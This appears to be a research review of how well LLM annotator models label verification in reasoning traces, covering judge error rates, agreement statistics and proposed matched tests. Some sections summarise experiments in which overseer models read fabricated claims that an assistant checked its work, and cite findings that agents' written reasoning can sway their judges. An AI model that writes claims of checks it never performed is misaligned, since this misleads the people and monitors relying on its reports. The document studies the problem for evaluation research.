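Both judges' figures for step 1,900 are 12.9%, near the panel's figure, so an audit of that checkpoint alone would have made them look equally good. They differ at the base model, where about 95% of the Qwen judge's labels would be wrong even if it caught every real revision.

Kou and colleagues had decided in advance what to do if the audit failed to support the judge's labels, and they accordingly moved the results that depend on those labels out of the main text, including the fall from 51% to 42%. If the judge labels too much of the base model's text as revision, it will also do so after "wait", so the 51% figure is probably too high. The fall is therefore poor evidence that revisions followed announcements less often.

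### Error rates that must have changed

One might hope that an annotator model makes the same errors at every checkpoint, so that its rates are off but its trends are sound. The audit's figures allow a test of this. Let *p* be the true share of revisions, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. The share that the judge labels as revisions is then

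observed share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

With the panel's rates as the true ones, the Qwen judge gives two equations:

- base model: 0.013*s* + 0.987*f* = 0.260
- step 1,900: 0.159*s* + 0.841*f* = 0.129

Subtracting the base equation from the other leaves 0.146(*s* − *f*) = −0.131, so *s* − *f* is about −0.90. Substituting this into either equation gives *f* ≈ 0.27 and *s* ≈ −0.63. A sensitivity is a share of real revisions and cannot be negative, so no constant pair of error rates produces these numbers. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b gives a sensitivity of about 0.79 and a false-positive rate of about 0.005, both of which are possible.

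The equations also show that the Qwen judge's false-positive rate fell by roughly ten points or more between the base model and step 1,900. Real revisions are so rare in the base model that the rate there must be 25% or 26%, whatever the judge's sensitivity. At step 1,900 it can be at most about 15%, and it would be that high only if the judge missed every real revision. Some feature of the base model's ordinary sentences led this judge to label them as revisions, and reinforcement learning made that feature less common.

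All four figures come from the same small sample of 60 sentences. The 95% interval for the panel's rate at step 1,900 runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. If we hold the other three figures fixed, the implied sensitivity is about −3.9 at the low end and −0.11 at the high end, so it is negative, and therefore impossible, across the whole interval. The panel's rate would have to be about 51% for the sensitivity to reach zero. But the other three figures are uncertain too. Constant error rates can't explain the point estimates, but we can't tell from this calculation how much of the gap between those estimates is due to chance in sampling.

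Kou and colleagues note that labeling errors would bias the ranking of checkpoints if they changed between checkpoints, but not if they stayed the same. Their audits are too small to rule out such changes. They also have evidence that the Qwen judge's errors depend on the text being labeled, so no single fixed factor could correct its counts. In a separate audit of passages that follow an inserted "Wait", the judge found only 26.8% of the revisions and had a specificity of 93.9%.

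### What the judge may have mistaken for revisions

The paper does not describe the sentences that the Qwen judge wrongly labeled. Some may have announced a check without carrying it out. Kou and colleagues quote sentences from the base model such as "Wait, is that correct?" and "Wait, that can't be right." Even without "Wait," the first sentence questions a result and changes nothing, and a judge that relies on wording could easily label it a revision.

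However, many of the wrongly labeled sentences probably did not contain "wait". The base model writes the word about 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens. For a quarter of all sentences to contain it, the average sentence would have to be about 50 tokens long, but sentences that open with "wait" average only 11.8 words. These wrongly labeled sentences could have announced a revision in other words, or they could have been ordinary calculation. The ten reflective words from the *DeepSeek-R1* count, which include "but" and "however", occur 13.7 times per 1,000 tokens in the base model, and GPT-4o appears to have labeled ordinary calculation as checking in one of the *SimpleRL-Zoo* examples.

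The audit shows that a judge counted revisions that had not happened, but it does not show that announcements caused these errors. Kou and colleagues released the labeled sentences and their annotation guidelines, so sorting the errors by hand would take little work.

The panel also judged whether individual uses of "wait" from earlier stages of training were reflective. It judged 2 of 27 reflective after pretraining and 15 of 27 (56%) after mid-training, when the word had become common. The researchers had required 75% before they would describe the mid-training uses as reflective, so they reported only how often the word occurs. Keyword counts can therefore overstate reflection, since the panel judged that 12 of the 27 mid-training uses did not express it.

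### How far people agree with one another

Human labelers also sometimes disagree about checking, and an annotator model is unlikely to agree with them more often than they agree with each other. The audit did not record how often the panel's members disagreed, but two other projects measured disagreement among human labelers.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, divided traces from code generation and bug fixing into segments and gave each segment one of six labels. Their "verification" label is for checking a proposed answer with examples, edge cases or expected test behavior. Three annotators independently labeled 92 segments and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labelers) of 0.79.

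Two of the annotators then used the finished guideline on 3,943 new segments. Their kappa was 0.57, and they disagreed on 1,240 segments, nearly a third. Huang and colleagues attribute this to boundary cases, which stayed common outside the material they had used to write the guideline. An audit that relies on a small validation sample can therefore overstate agreement. The Qwen judge's 0.64 looks respectable next to the 0.57 between two trained people with a shared guideline, though the two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

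A more detailed scheme produced much higher agreement. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides a trace into steps, usually sentences, and gives each step one of eight main labels, such as reasoning, planning or reflection. It then connects the steps with 14 kinds of labeled links. Four of the authors labeled 31 traces, with two people labeling each trace independently before comparing their work. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was 0.885 for the steps and 0.919 for the links.

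The scheme is useful here because it records announcing a check and doing it separately. A "verify" link runs from a result to the plan to check it. In one of the paper's examples, it connects "So, a + b = 7/2" to "But let me double-check." An "execute" link runs from a plan to the step that carries it out. For Version A of the Countdown puzzle, an annotator would probably draw a "verify" link to "Let me verify" and a "positive" link, used for approval, to "Yes, correct". There would be no "execute" link, because no step carries out the plan. Version B would have one, leading to the arithmetic.

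This only helps if researchers use both links. Lee and colleagues describe a reasoning step with a "verify" link to a plan as the pattern that indicates verification. Counting only that pattern would include Version A and leave out Version C, which has no plan to link to.

Earlier schemes for the structure of long traces, including *ReJump*, have been criticized because their developers did not test whether several people would apply them in the same way. The criticism is fair, because if two people can't agree on what counts as a verification move, a model's count of such moves has no clear meaning, however consistently the model counts. But agreement alone does not show that a definition picks out enacted checks, since two people who follow a lenient rule can both label Version A as a check.

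The annotators in *ReasoningFlow* disagreed most often over whether a step was reasoning or something else. In one example, one annotator labeled the model's sentence "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X" as reasoning, and the other labeled it as planning. Even though they had helped develop the scheme, they disagreed about where to draw the line between doing a calculation and announcing it.

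### How far annotator models agree with people

Lee and colleagues also compared five annotator models with their human labels. Gemini 3 Flash did best on steps, with an alpha of 0.820, compared with 0.885 between people. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on links, with 0.677 compared with 0.919 between people, and GPT-5-mini reached only 0.444. The models were much worse at labeling how steps relate than at labeling what kind of step each one is. Deciding whether a check took place depends partly on how steps relate, because the annotator has to connect an announced check with the work that should follow it.

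One common error of Gemini 3.1 Pro was labeling other kinds of steps as reasoning. These included reflections, which are comments such as "This seems off" that add nothing to the solution. If an annotator model labels "Yes, correct" as reasoning, a passage with no reasoning will seem to contain some.

Agreement also depends on how people are asked to check the labels. One person reviewed the automatic labels of 30 further traces and corrected whatever seemed wrong. The links had an F1 score of 0.869 against these corrections (F1 combines the share of true links that the model finds with the share of its links that are true). The best model scored 0.646 against labels that people made from scratch. The comparison is rough because the traces were different, but Lee and colleagues also expect labels made from scratch to give lower agreement. A reviewer who sees "verification" next to "Let me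 verify. Yes, correct" may well accept the label.

Agreement was far worse in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the open model GPT-OSS-120B label 947,383 steps from 27,803 agent runs, and it had to copy a short quotation from the step for each label. They compared its labels with one person's on 56 steps from eight runs. Kappa was 0.30 over all ten groups of behavior, but −0.16 for "Evaluate" and −0.06 for "Reflection", the two groups whose names come closest to checking.

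These values are negative because the person and the model did not apply either label to the same step. The person marked 7 of the 56 steps as "Evaluate" and the model marked 9. With no step in common, they would agree only on the 40 steps that neither marked, which gives the reported kappa of −0.16. With one step in common, kappa would be about −0.02. The figures for "Reflection", 6 steps against 2, also fit only if no step was shared. With so few cases this is no worse than guessing, since random marking would produce about one shared "Evaluate" step on average and quite often none. But the result does not support the model's labels for these two groups, and the quotation requirement evidently did not help.

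The same labels do well on tests of consistency. Zhao and colleagues kept only features of behavior that stayed stable when they split the runs in half and that ranked models similarly across tasks. The share of "Reflection" labels had a split-half reliability of 0.90. Its consistency across tasks was 0.71, the highest of the 31 features based on behavior labels that they kept. The labels therefore measure something that differs between models, but it may be a habit of wording, which would be just as stable.

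Agreement between two annotator models is also inconclusive, because both may credit a trace with checking when it only announces a check. Kou and colleagues call this agreement consistency and reserve the word validity for agreement with people. Two Claude models they used to produce reference labels agreed on 71.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.54. Any shared errors of this kind would have raised the agreement rate.

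### Why good overall agreement can hide the error

Each of these comparisons gives a figure for all the text or for a whole category. None reports how often an annotator counts an announced check as checking when no check follows. Three features of such figures can hide this error.

One is rarity, which can raise kappa, as the earlier example of 20 passages showed. Other measures can hide the error more thoroughly. Suppose that 100 sentences contain 4 real revisions, 6 sentences that announce a revision without making one, and 90 sentences of plain calculation. An annotator that labels the first two groups as revisions agrees with a careful reader on 94% of the sentences, even though 60% of its revision labels are false. Kappa is about 0.55, which is low enough to suggest a problem.

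Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which drops less sharply when a category is rare. In this example, AC1 is 0.93. For another of their audits, in which 59 labeled sentences contained few revisions, Kou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.19 and an AC1 of 0.79 for the Qwen judge. Their reason for adding AC1 is sound, because kappa can be low for rare categories even when a judge makes few mistakes. But AC1 makes mistakes harder to see when they are concentrated in the few sentences that matter.

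Pooling many labels can also hide disagreement about one of them. The alpha of 0.919 for links in *ReasoningFlow* covers 122,630 pairs of steps, most of which have no link. If each of the 1,657 steps had 1.5 incoming links, which is typical of the automatically labeled traces, about 98% of the pairs would be unlinked, and an alpha of 0.919 would allow about 400 disagreements. If there were 100 "verify" links, the annotators could have disagreed about all of them and still reached that alpha. This is very unlikely, but only a separate figure for "verify" would rule it out.

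Weighting may explain how the Qwen judge combined a kappa of 0.64 with a reversed trend. In a stratified sample, sentences stand for different amounts of text. If sentences with no marker and no hit from the rule make up 80% of the base model's text, and the sample contains ten of them, each stands for 8% of the text. If the judge wrongly labels three of these ten as revisions, its estimated revision rate rises by 24 percentage points, but an unweighted kappa reflects only three disagreements out of 60. In a sample of that size, a couple of sentences could account for the difference between a kappa of 0.64 and one of 0.71.

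### A sample that would expose it

Researchers need to search for empty announcements deliberately, because a random sample may contain few or none. If 2% of passages are empty announcements, a random sample of 60 will contain about one on average and has a 30% chance of containing none.

Researchers could begin by searching the traces for phrases such as "let me verify" and "double-check", and then have people read what follows. For each passage, the readers would judge separately whether the model announces a check and whether it shows any checking work. Their answers would sort the passages into the four cells of the Countdown table. To cover unannounced checks, the sample also needs passages without the phrases, preferably some in which the model repeats a calculation or compares a value with a condition.

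The passages have to be long enough to include any work that follows an announcement. Several sentences after the announcement, along with the result it refers to, would usually be enough. The readers should label from scratch and independently before discussing the passages, so the project can report how often people disagree about each cell.

The annotator model would then label the same passages, and the researchers would report its error rate for empty announcements separately. With 50 empty announcements, the margin of error is at most about 14 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 10. To support a claim about training, the researchers need this many from each checkpoint they compare, because the Qwen judge's errors were concentrated at the base model. They can then weight the passages to restore the true proportions when estimating how common checks are.

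The model's labels can also be used to choose passages for human review. Reading 50 passages that it labeled as verification at each checkpoint would show what share of them contain any actual checking. Far fewer would have been enough to reveal the problem in the OLMo-3 base model, where at least 95% of the Qwen judge's revision labels seem to have been wrong.

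## Experiments that change what a trace says and hold the work fixed

When human readers disagree with an annotator model about a check, the disagreement rarely shows what caused the model's error. A reasoning trace often includes both the announcement of a check and the check itself in the same few sentences, so the label could depend on the wording, the work or both. Experimenters can separate the effects of wording and work by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

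### A matched test

A full test would use sets of four passages that give the same Countdown puzzle and proposed expression and differ only in what comes next. In Version B, the model announces a check and does the arithmetic. Version C has only the arithmetic, and a passage similar to Version A has only the announcement. The fourth passage ends after the expression. The annotator model would label each passage in a separate prompt so that it could not compare them.

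Suppose it labeled these shares of the passages as verification:

| | With arithmetic | Without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 95% | 60% |
| **Not announced** | 50% | 5% |

In these invented figures, an announcement adds 55 percentage points when there is no arithmetic and 45 when there is. Arithmetic adds 35 points to announced passages and 45 to unannounced ones. An annotator that labeled only enacted checks would have 100% in the left column and 0% in the right. One that relied only on wording would have 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom.

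Version A contains both an announcement, "Let me verify", and a verdict, "Yes, correct". An annotator might respond to either, so the test needs passages with only one of them. Deleting the arithmetic also shortens a passage, and annotators may take length for thoroughness, so the experimenters should fill the gap with neutral text, such as a reminder of the rules of the game. Some sets should have a wrong expression, as in Version D. Human readers should confirm that each edited passage still belongs in its cell. Given the figures above, 100 sets would be enough to estimate the 55-point effect to within about 10 points.

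The guideline matters as much as the passages. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines the codebooks that researchers give to annotators, distinguishes several reasons why a model's label may differ from the reference label. The model may fail to apply a clear rule, the codebook may leave out the distinction, or the reference label may be doubtful. The matched test should use a guideline that requires visible work, so that a lenient guideline cannot explain the result. Repeating the test with the published guidelines would show how much their looser wording adds to the effect.

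Experimenters could take some unannounced checks from model traces instead of writing them all. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, discouraged or blocked words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" while models worked on four benchmarks. The models could still verify results without these markers. Their traces would provide realistic passages like Version C, but not matched pairs, because a model that cannot write "wait" may do different work as well as use different words.

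No published study appears to have run the matched test on behavior labels. The closest experiments vary the claims of checking shown to a judge, the words a model has to continue from, or the definition given to an annotator.

### Claims of checking in front of a judge

The simplest of these experiments add only a few words. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases imitating reasoning significantly influenced the verdicts of reasoning models acting as judges, and calls this superficial reflection bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for this bias by having a judge compare two responses. The better response comes first, and the experimenters insert "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two without changing either. A judge that now favors the second response is reacting to words that contain no reasoning. But the judge only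 picks the better response and does not decide whether either one contains a check.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a much fuller experiment on what happens when one model oversees another and reads both its answer and an account of how carefully it worked. The account might make the overseer too ready to accept the answer, or more suspicious of it, since every extra claim is one more thing to confirm.

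The experiment has 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is within budget and has good food and good service. The overseer sees four restaurants with their price tiers, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, and the wrong one is Chateau West, which is too expensive. One excerpt complains about an $80 meal for two there. In all 19 tasks, the wrong option fails exactly one requirement, and a review that reveals the failure is always on screen.

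The recommendation came with one of four accounts of the assistant's work:

- no account
- a concise account in four steps, ending with the selection
- a detailed account, with a line for each requirement, such as "Checked 'budget'", and a statement that the restaurant satisfies it
- the detailed account plus a claim to have specifically re-examined the evidence on one requirement and confirmed it

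When the recommendation was wrong, the re-examined requirement was the one the restaurant violated, so the added claim was false. Chen and colleagues call this the flawed-verification trace.

They also varied whether each review excerpt named the restaurant it described, keeping the text otherwise the same. Five overseers judged every combination three times, for a total of 5 × 19 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable. Each overseer was told that it was an independent reviewer, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that it should verify claims against the evidence before accepting or rejecting.

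A template produced all the accounts, so no model had checked anything. The last account resembles Version A when the recommendation is correct, with a claimed check and a true conclusion, and Version D when it is wrong. No account quoted a review or compared a price with a budget, so none resembles Version B or C. The experiment therefore varies how much checking the text claims while visible checking stays at zero.

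### More suspicion, and no missed errors

The overseers rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations with no account, 99.5% with the concise one and 100% with each of the two longer ones. An overseer that rejected everything would also score 100%, so Chen and colleagues checked the reasons the overseers gave. In 98.1% of these rejections, the overseer named the requirement that the restaurant violated.

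The accounts did change how often the overseers rejected correct recommendations. The table shows each overseer's rejection rate with no account and with the flawed-verification trace.

| Overseer | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
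| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | no clear trend |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | no trend |

Across all five, each step up the scale of accounts multiplied the odds of a false rejection by 1.44.

Chen and colleagues describe the change with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells two kinds of case apart from how readily it gives one of the verdicts. If *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that it rejects, *F* the share of correct ones that it rejects, and *z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

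*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means more readiness to reject. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, *d′* rose from 2.42 with no account to 2.68 with the flawed-verification trace, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers had become more suspicious of everything, so the fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% does not show that they had become worse at recognizing errors. The values of *d′* are rough because *z* is infinite for a share of 100%, so the calculation depends on a standard correction.

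When the reviews did not name the restaurants, about 60% of the false rejections came with the explanation that the overseer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding the names removed this explanation, but false rejections still rose with the length of the account in the three open-weight models. About half of the remaining explanations cited evidence against the restaurant. Most of the others treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it. An annotator with a strict guideline might similarly refuse to credit a real but briefly written check.

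The two Claude models, which Chen and colleagues treat as frontier models, look steadier, more clearly with restaurant names than without. With names, the trend was exactly flat for Opus 4.7 and weak for Opus 4.6. Without names, their false rejections rose by 8 and 11 points. Neither rise was statistically clear, but the confidence intervals for both trends include Gemma's estimated trend, so the Claude models may have been just as susceptible as Gemma. The evidence that they are steadier also comes from only 19 tasks and two models from the same company.

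The comparison closest to the matched test is between the two longest accounts, which differ by a single claimed check. Adding that claim barely changed the results. Pooled false rejections stayed at 60% when the reviews lacked names, and Qwen's went from 98% to 96%. However, the detailed account already has a line for every requirement, including the violated one, so the added claim repeats an earlier one. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what claiming the check the first time does.

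Chen and colleagues argue that the overseers responded to claims of verification rather than length, because the longest account did not produce the most rejections. But the longest account also contains the most claims, so this leveling off counts equally against their own explanation. They also point out that adding restaurant names reduced false rejections without changing the length of the account. Length is therefore not the only influence, but this result does not show which feature of a longer account matters. An account padded with neutral text would have separated the effect of length from the effect of claims.

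### Why accepting an answer differs from labeling a check

These results are only indirect evidence about behavior labels, because the overseers answered a different question. An overseer reading Version D can calculate that (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 is 208 and reject the answer. If a researcher then asks the same model which behaviors the passage contains, it can still reply "verification", because the passage includes the words "Let me verify". The two responses don't contradict each other, so a model could catch every wrong answer and still label every empty announcement as a check.

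False rejections also don't show whether an overseer believes the assistant did the checking. An overseer that rejects Le Sel may believe that the assistant examined the reviews and reached the wrong conclusion, or that it examined nothing. The decision is the same either way, but only the second belief would lead an annotator to withhold the label.

The overseer and annotator models also have different evidence. The overseers had the reviews on screen and could do the checking themselves, whether or not they trusted the assistant's account. An annotator deciding whether Version A contains a check has no comparable source to consult. The absence of arithmetic should count against the label, but a reader has to look deliberately to notice it. The overseers were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which encouraged this kind of scrutiny, whereas an annotation guideline normally describes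 behaviors to find.

The effect on labels may not even have the same direction. More claims of checking led the susceptible overseers to demand more proof. The same claims could make an annotator stricter about what counts as verification, or could give it more passages that look like verification. The experiment shows that how a model describes its own diligence can change another model's decision when the answer and the evidence stay the same. A similar influence on labels is therefore plausible, but the experiment doesn't indicate its size or direction.

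The high detection rate also does not generalize to all oversight. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an elaborate account could hide an error when the evidence against it is hard to find. As counter-evidence, *Gaming the Judge* reports that the written reasoning of agents (models that act through tools) can sway the models that judge their work.

Their materials could be adapted to the matched test fairly easily. A new set of accounts would quote the relevant review for each requirement, sometimes with the words "I checked" and sometimes without. Annotators would then judge whether each account shows checking work, instead of whether the recommendation is right.

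### Putting "Wait," into a model's mouth

Kou and colleagues inserted an announcement of reconsideration at an earlier point in a model's reasoning and looked at what the model wrote next. The steps before the insertion stay fixed but the later work can vary, so the experiment tests whether announcing a reconsideration leads the model to reconsider.

One experiment used 300 partial solutions from OLMo-3 traces, each ending with a correct step after which the model had originally continued without revising anything. "Wait," or "Next," was added to the end of each partial solution, and the model continued from there. The neutral "Next," controls for the effect of inserting any word. Other versions had "Hold on,", "Hmm,", "Okay," or no insertion. Each model produced four continuations of every version. The Qwen judge from the sentence audit then decided, without seeing the inserted word, whether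 the first three sentences of each continuation revised the correct step.

| Inserted text | Judged revisions, base model | Judged revisions, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

By these labels, "Wait," produced 6.7 percentage points more revisions than "Next," in the base model and 15.3 points more after reinforcement learning. "Hold on," had as large an effect, so the effect does not seem to depend on the particular word. The effect of "Wait," was 36.2 points even in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes the word on its own. The effect in OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning also appeared with a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, but was only about 6 points.

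The panel of human experts labeled 40 of the continuations without knowing the main judge's answers, and agreed with the judge only weakly. Kappa was 0.3, below the threshold that Kou and colleagues had set in advance. The judge found only 26.8% of the revisions in this audit, with a specificity of 93.9%.

The equation from the sentence audit shows how little the judged percentages reveal about the true ones. Solving it for the true share gives

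*p* = (observed share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the sensitivity, 0.268, and *f* the false-positive rate, 1 − 0.939 = 0.061. For "Wait," after reinforcement learning, *p* is (0.208 − 0.061) / 0.207, or about 71%, instead of the judged 20.8%. For the base model without an insertion, it is (0.038 − 0.061) / 0.207, or about −11%, which is impossible. A judge cannot wrongly label 6.1% of the continuations without a revision if it labels only 3.8% of all continuations. The error rates from the audit must therefore be imprecise, or differ between versions, or both. The true effect of "Wait," could be several times larger than the judged effect, or it could partly reflect how the judge reads the sentences that tend to follow the word.

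In case the judge proved unreliable, Kou and colleagues registered a second measure before calculating the result. It uses a program instead of a judge to detect whether the continuation restates the last quantity with a different value. By this measure, "Wait," had no detectable effect after reinforcement learning, with a difference from "Next," of −1.2 points (confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0). But the measure failed validation. Another model, Qwen3-32B, confirmed only 5 of 50 value changes that the program had flagged, and the program missed all 19 of the judged revisions that Qwen3-32B labeled as value changes. The program also could not be applied to 172 of the 300 partial solutions, because their last step contained no equation that it could extract.

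Finding no effect on this measure is therefore uninformative, and Kou and colleagues rightly call the whole insertion test inconclusive about whether "Wait," causes revisions. The test would also miss sound checks, because all the inserted words follow correct steps, and a sound check of a correct step ends by keeping it. If a model writes "Wait," and then redoes the arithmetic and confirms the result, both measures record that nothing happened. Even a perfect judge of revisions would miss such a check. It would be better to measure whether the model recomputed the step or compared it with a condition, whether or not it then revised the step.

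### A strict definition under a familiar name

The matched test assumes that an annotator model will apply a strict definition if given one. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on political texts by attaching each definition to the wrong label, while leaving the texts and the definitions unchanged. For example, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". An annotator that follows the codebook should then label a march "rally", while one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words will still label it "march".

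The study used three collections: news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. The main annotator, Mistral-7B, labeled 1,000 documents from each collection under ten rearrangements.

| Collection | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
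| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

The model rarely followed the definitions, and for two collections most of its answers matched neither the definitions nor the label names. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the definitions somewhat more often. It did so for 24.5% of the protest reports and 24.5% of the violence reports, but for none of the party platform sentences. It kept the original label in 45% to 57% of cases.

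Additional training did not solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on human labels from each collection. In every case, this improved ordinary accuracy but also made the models more likely to keep the original label when the definitions had changed. Adherence to the definitions rose reliably in only one of six cases, by about 2 points. If a project trains an annotator on old, lenient labels for "verification" and later tightens the written definition, the labels might barely change.

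In everyday usage, "verification" can include saying "let me verify that" and glancing at the page. If annotator models use the word this loosely by default, a guideline that requires a visible recomputation has to override that default.

However, a strict definition of verification is a much smaller departure than calling a march a rally. It narrows a familiar category without changing how central cases, such as Version B, are classified. A model might adopt it more easily than an arbitrary swap, but it might also treat the strict definition as the ordinary one. Mishra and colleagues state that their audit tests whether models adopt a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether they learn a new boundary. They also used open-weight models that are older and mostly smaller than annotators such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The audit is therefore a reason to test whether an annotator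 follows a strict definition, but weak evidence about how often it would fail to.

In another experiment, examples had more influence than definitions. The prompt included the labeled documents most similar to the one being labeled. When all the definitions changed but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 score for the new scheme was at most 0.025. Relabeling the same examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.485 and 0.704.

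The model may not have understood the new definitions any better. With the original labels, a simple program that copies the most common label among the nearest examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples brought on two of the collections. Annotators may therefore be matching texts by surface resemblance. If every example of verification in a guideline opens with "let me verify", as several published ones do, the phrase is the easiest feature to match. A guideline could counter this by labeling Version B as a check and Version A, which contains the same phrase, as no check. It would also need to label Version C, which lacks the phrase, as a check, to show that the phrase is neither sufficient nor necessary.

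A project can also change the labels it uses. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) studies how language models infer mental health from young people's online conversations. Its codebook for sentences in the models' reasoning traces has one code for returning to or verifying earlier reasoning, and another for sentences in which the model reassures itself that a conclusion is correct "without performing a substantive verification". Version A fits the second code. An annotator that recognizes the passage as related to verification can then use that code instead of labeling the passage a real check, and the project also gets a count of empty reassurances.

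The matched test could measure how much the category's name affects the labels. Half of the prompts would call the category "verification" and the other half "recomputation or comparison shown in the text", and each name would appear once with a strict definition and once with a lenient one. If an annotator labeled Version A as verification equally often under both definitions, it would be ignoring the definition. If it followed the definition when only the name changed, the familiar word "verification" would be what caused it to ignore the definition before.

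## What announced checks contain when they are read closely

Edited passages can show whether an annotator model mistakes empty announcements for actual checks, but the harm from this error depends on how often real traces contain such announcements. Several research groups have classified large numbers of checks from real traces and described many as superficial, useless or unnecessary. However, they use these terms to mean quite different things, and no published study appears to count the announcements that no work follows.

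### Four things that look superficial

Suppose a model has already worked out that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is 32, and then writes that it will verify this. A critic might call any of these continuations superficial:

- Empty announcement: the model writes "Yes, correct" and shows no work, as in Version A.
- Repetition: it writes out the same three operations again in the same order.
- Confirmation by new work: it works backwards from the target, finds that 32 ÷ 4 = 8 and 8 − 3 = 5, and notes that 30 − 25 is also 5.
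- Ignored error: having proposed (30 + 25 − 3) × 4 instead, it calculates 208, notes that this is not 32, and gives the expression as its answer anyway.

Only the empty announcement lacks a check, so an annotator is right to label the other three cases as verification. Repetition is a weak check because it can catch an arithmetic slip but not a misreading of the puzzle. A reader also often can't tell whether the model recalculated a line or copied it. New work that confirms a result is a fully enacted check, even though the answer stays the same. When the model ignores an error, the check has found the problem but the model doesn't act on it. The "Let's try again" trace in *SimpleRL-Zoo* comes close to this, because the model keeps its answer after the answer fails the model's own test.

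A verdict with no visible check may carry some information. In traces from three models on contest mathematics and science questions, Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of steps followed by an approving remark were correct, compared with 66.2% of those followed by an uncertain remark and 45.6% of those followed by a critical one. The remarks therefore correlate with correctness to some extent, which fits the idea that a model can evaluate a step without writing the evaluation down. But some of the remarks may follow visible checks, and more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

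### Checks judged by the final answer

Within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, asked whether base models reflect before any reinforcement learning. They gave several base models 500 competition problems, collected eight responses per problem at each of ten randomness settings, and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Every model family tested except Llama produced such phrases.

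They saw four patterns in responses from one of the Qwen models. Some reflections confirmed a right answer, some corrected a wrong one, some changed a right answer to a wrong one, and some went in circles without reaching a valid answer. They called the last two patterns "superficial self-reflection". Under this definition, a page of algebra that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one is superficial, but writing "Yes, correct" after a right answer is not. The definition depends on where a response ends up, so any of the four things on the list above may or may not count as superficial.

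Liu and colleagues' count also depends on how often the model is wrong. In the smallest Qwen model, most of the phrases appeared in responses with wrong answers, and they conclude that base models are prone to superficial reflection. But if a model gets 70% of its answers wrong and writes "recheck" equally often in every response, 70% of the phrases will be in wrong responses whatever the rechecks contain. A response that loops also adds many phrases to the count. They also say that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, which is partly true by definition, since any training that raises accuracy will move reflections from wrong responses to right ones.

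In the same month, human readers applied a similar standard in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). People with master's degrees or doctorates annotated 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, and the annotators recorded whether each section contained reflection and whether the reflection was correct. About 67.8% of reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer.

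This figure doesn't depend on what an annotator model labels as checking. However, the researchers had screened the traces for likely errors before people read them, and in a trace that ends in error, even a careful check may not help. A useless reflection could be an empty announcement, a repetition, an ignored error or a sound check of a step that turned out not to matter.

### Checks judged by whether the result changes

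Later studies examined whether a check changed anything. The largest, *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to read each trace and record every line that gave a possible answer to the problem. They defined a reflection as the text between one such answer and the next, and used a program to grade the answers.

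More than 90% of these reflections kept the same answer or replaced one correct form of it with another. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

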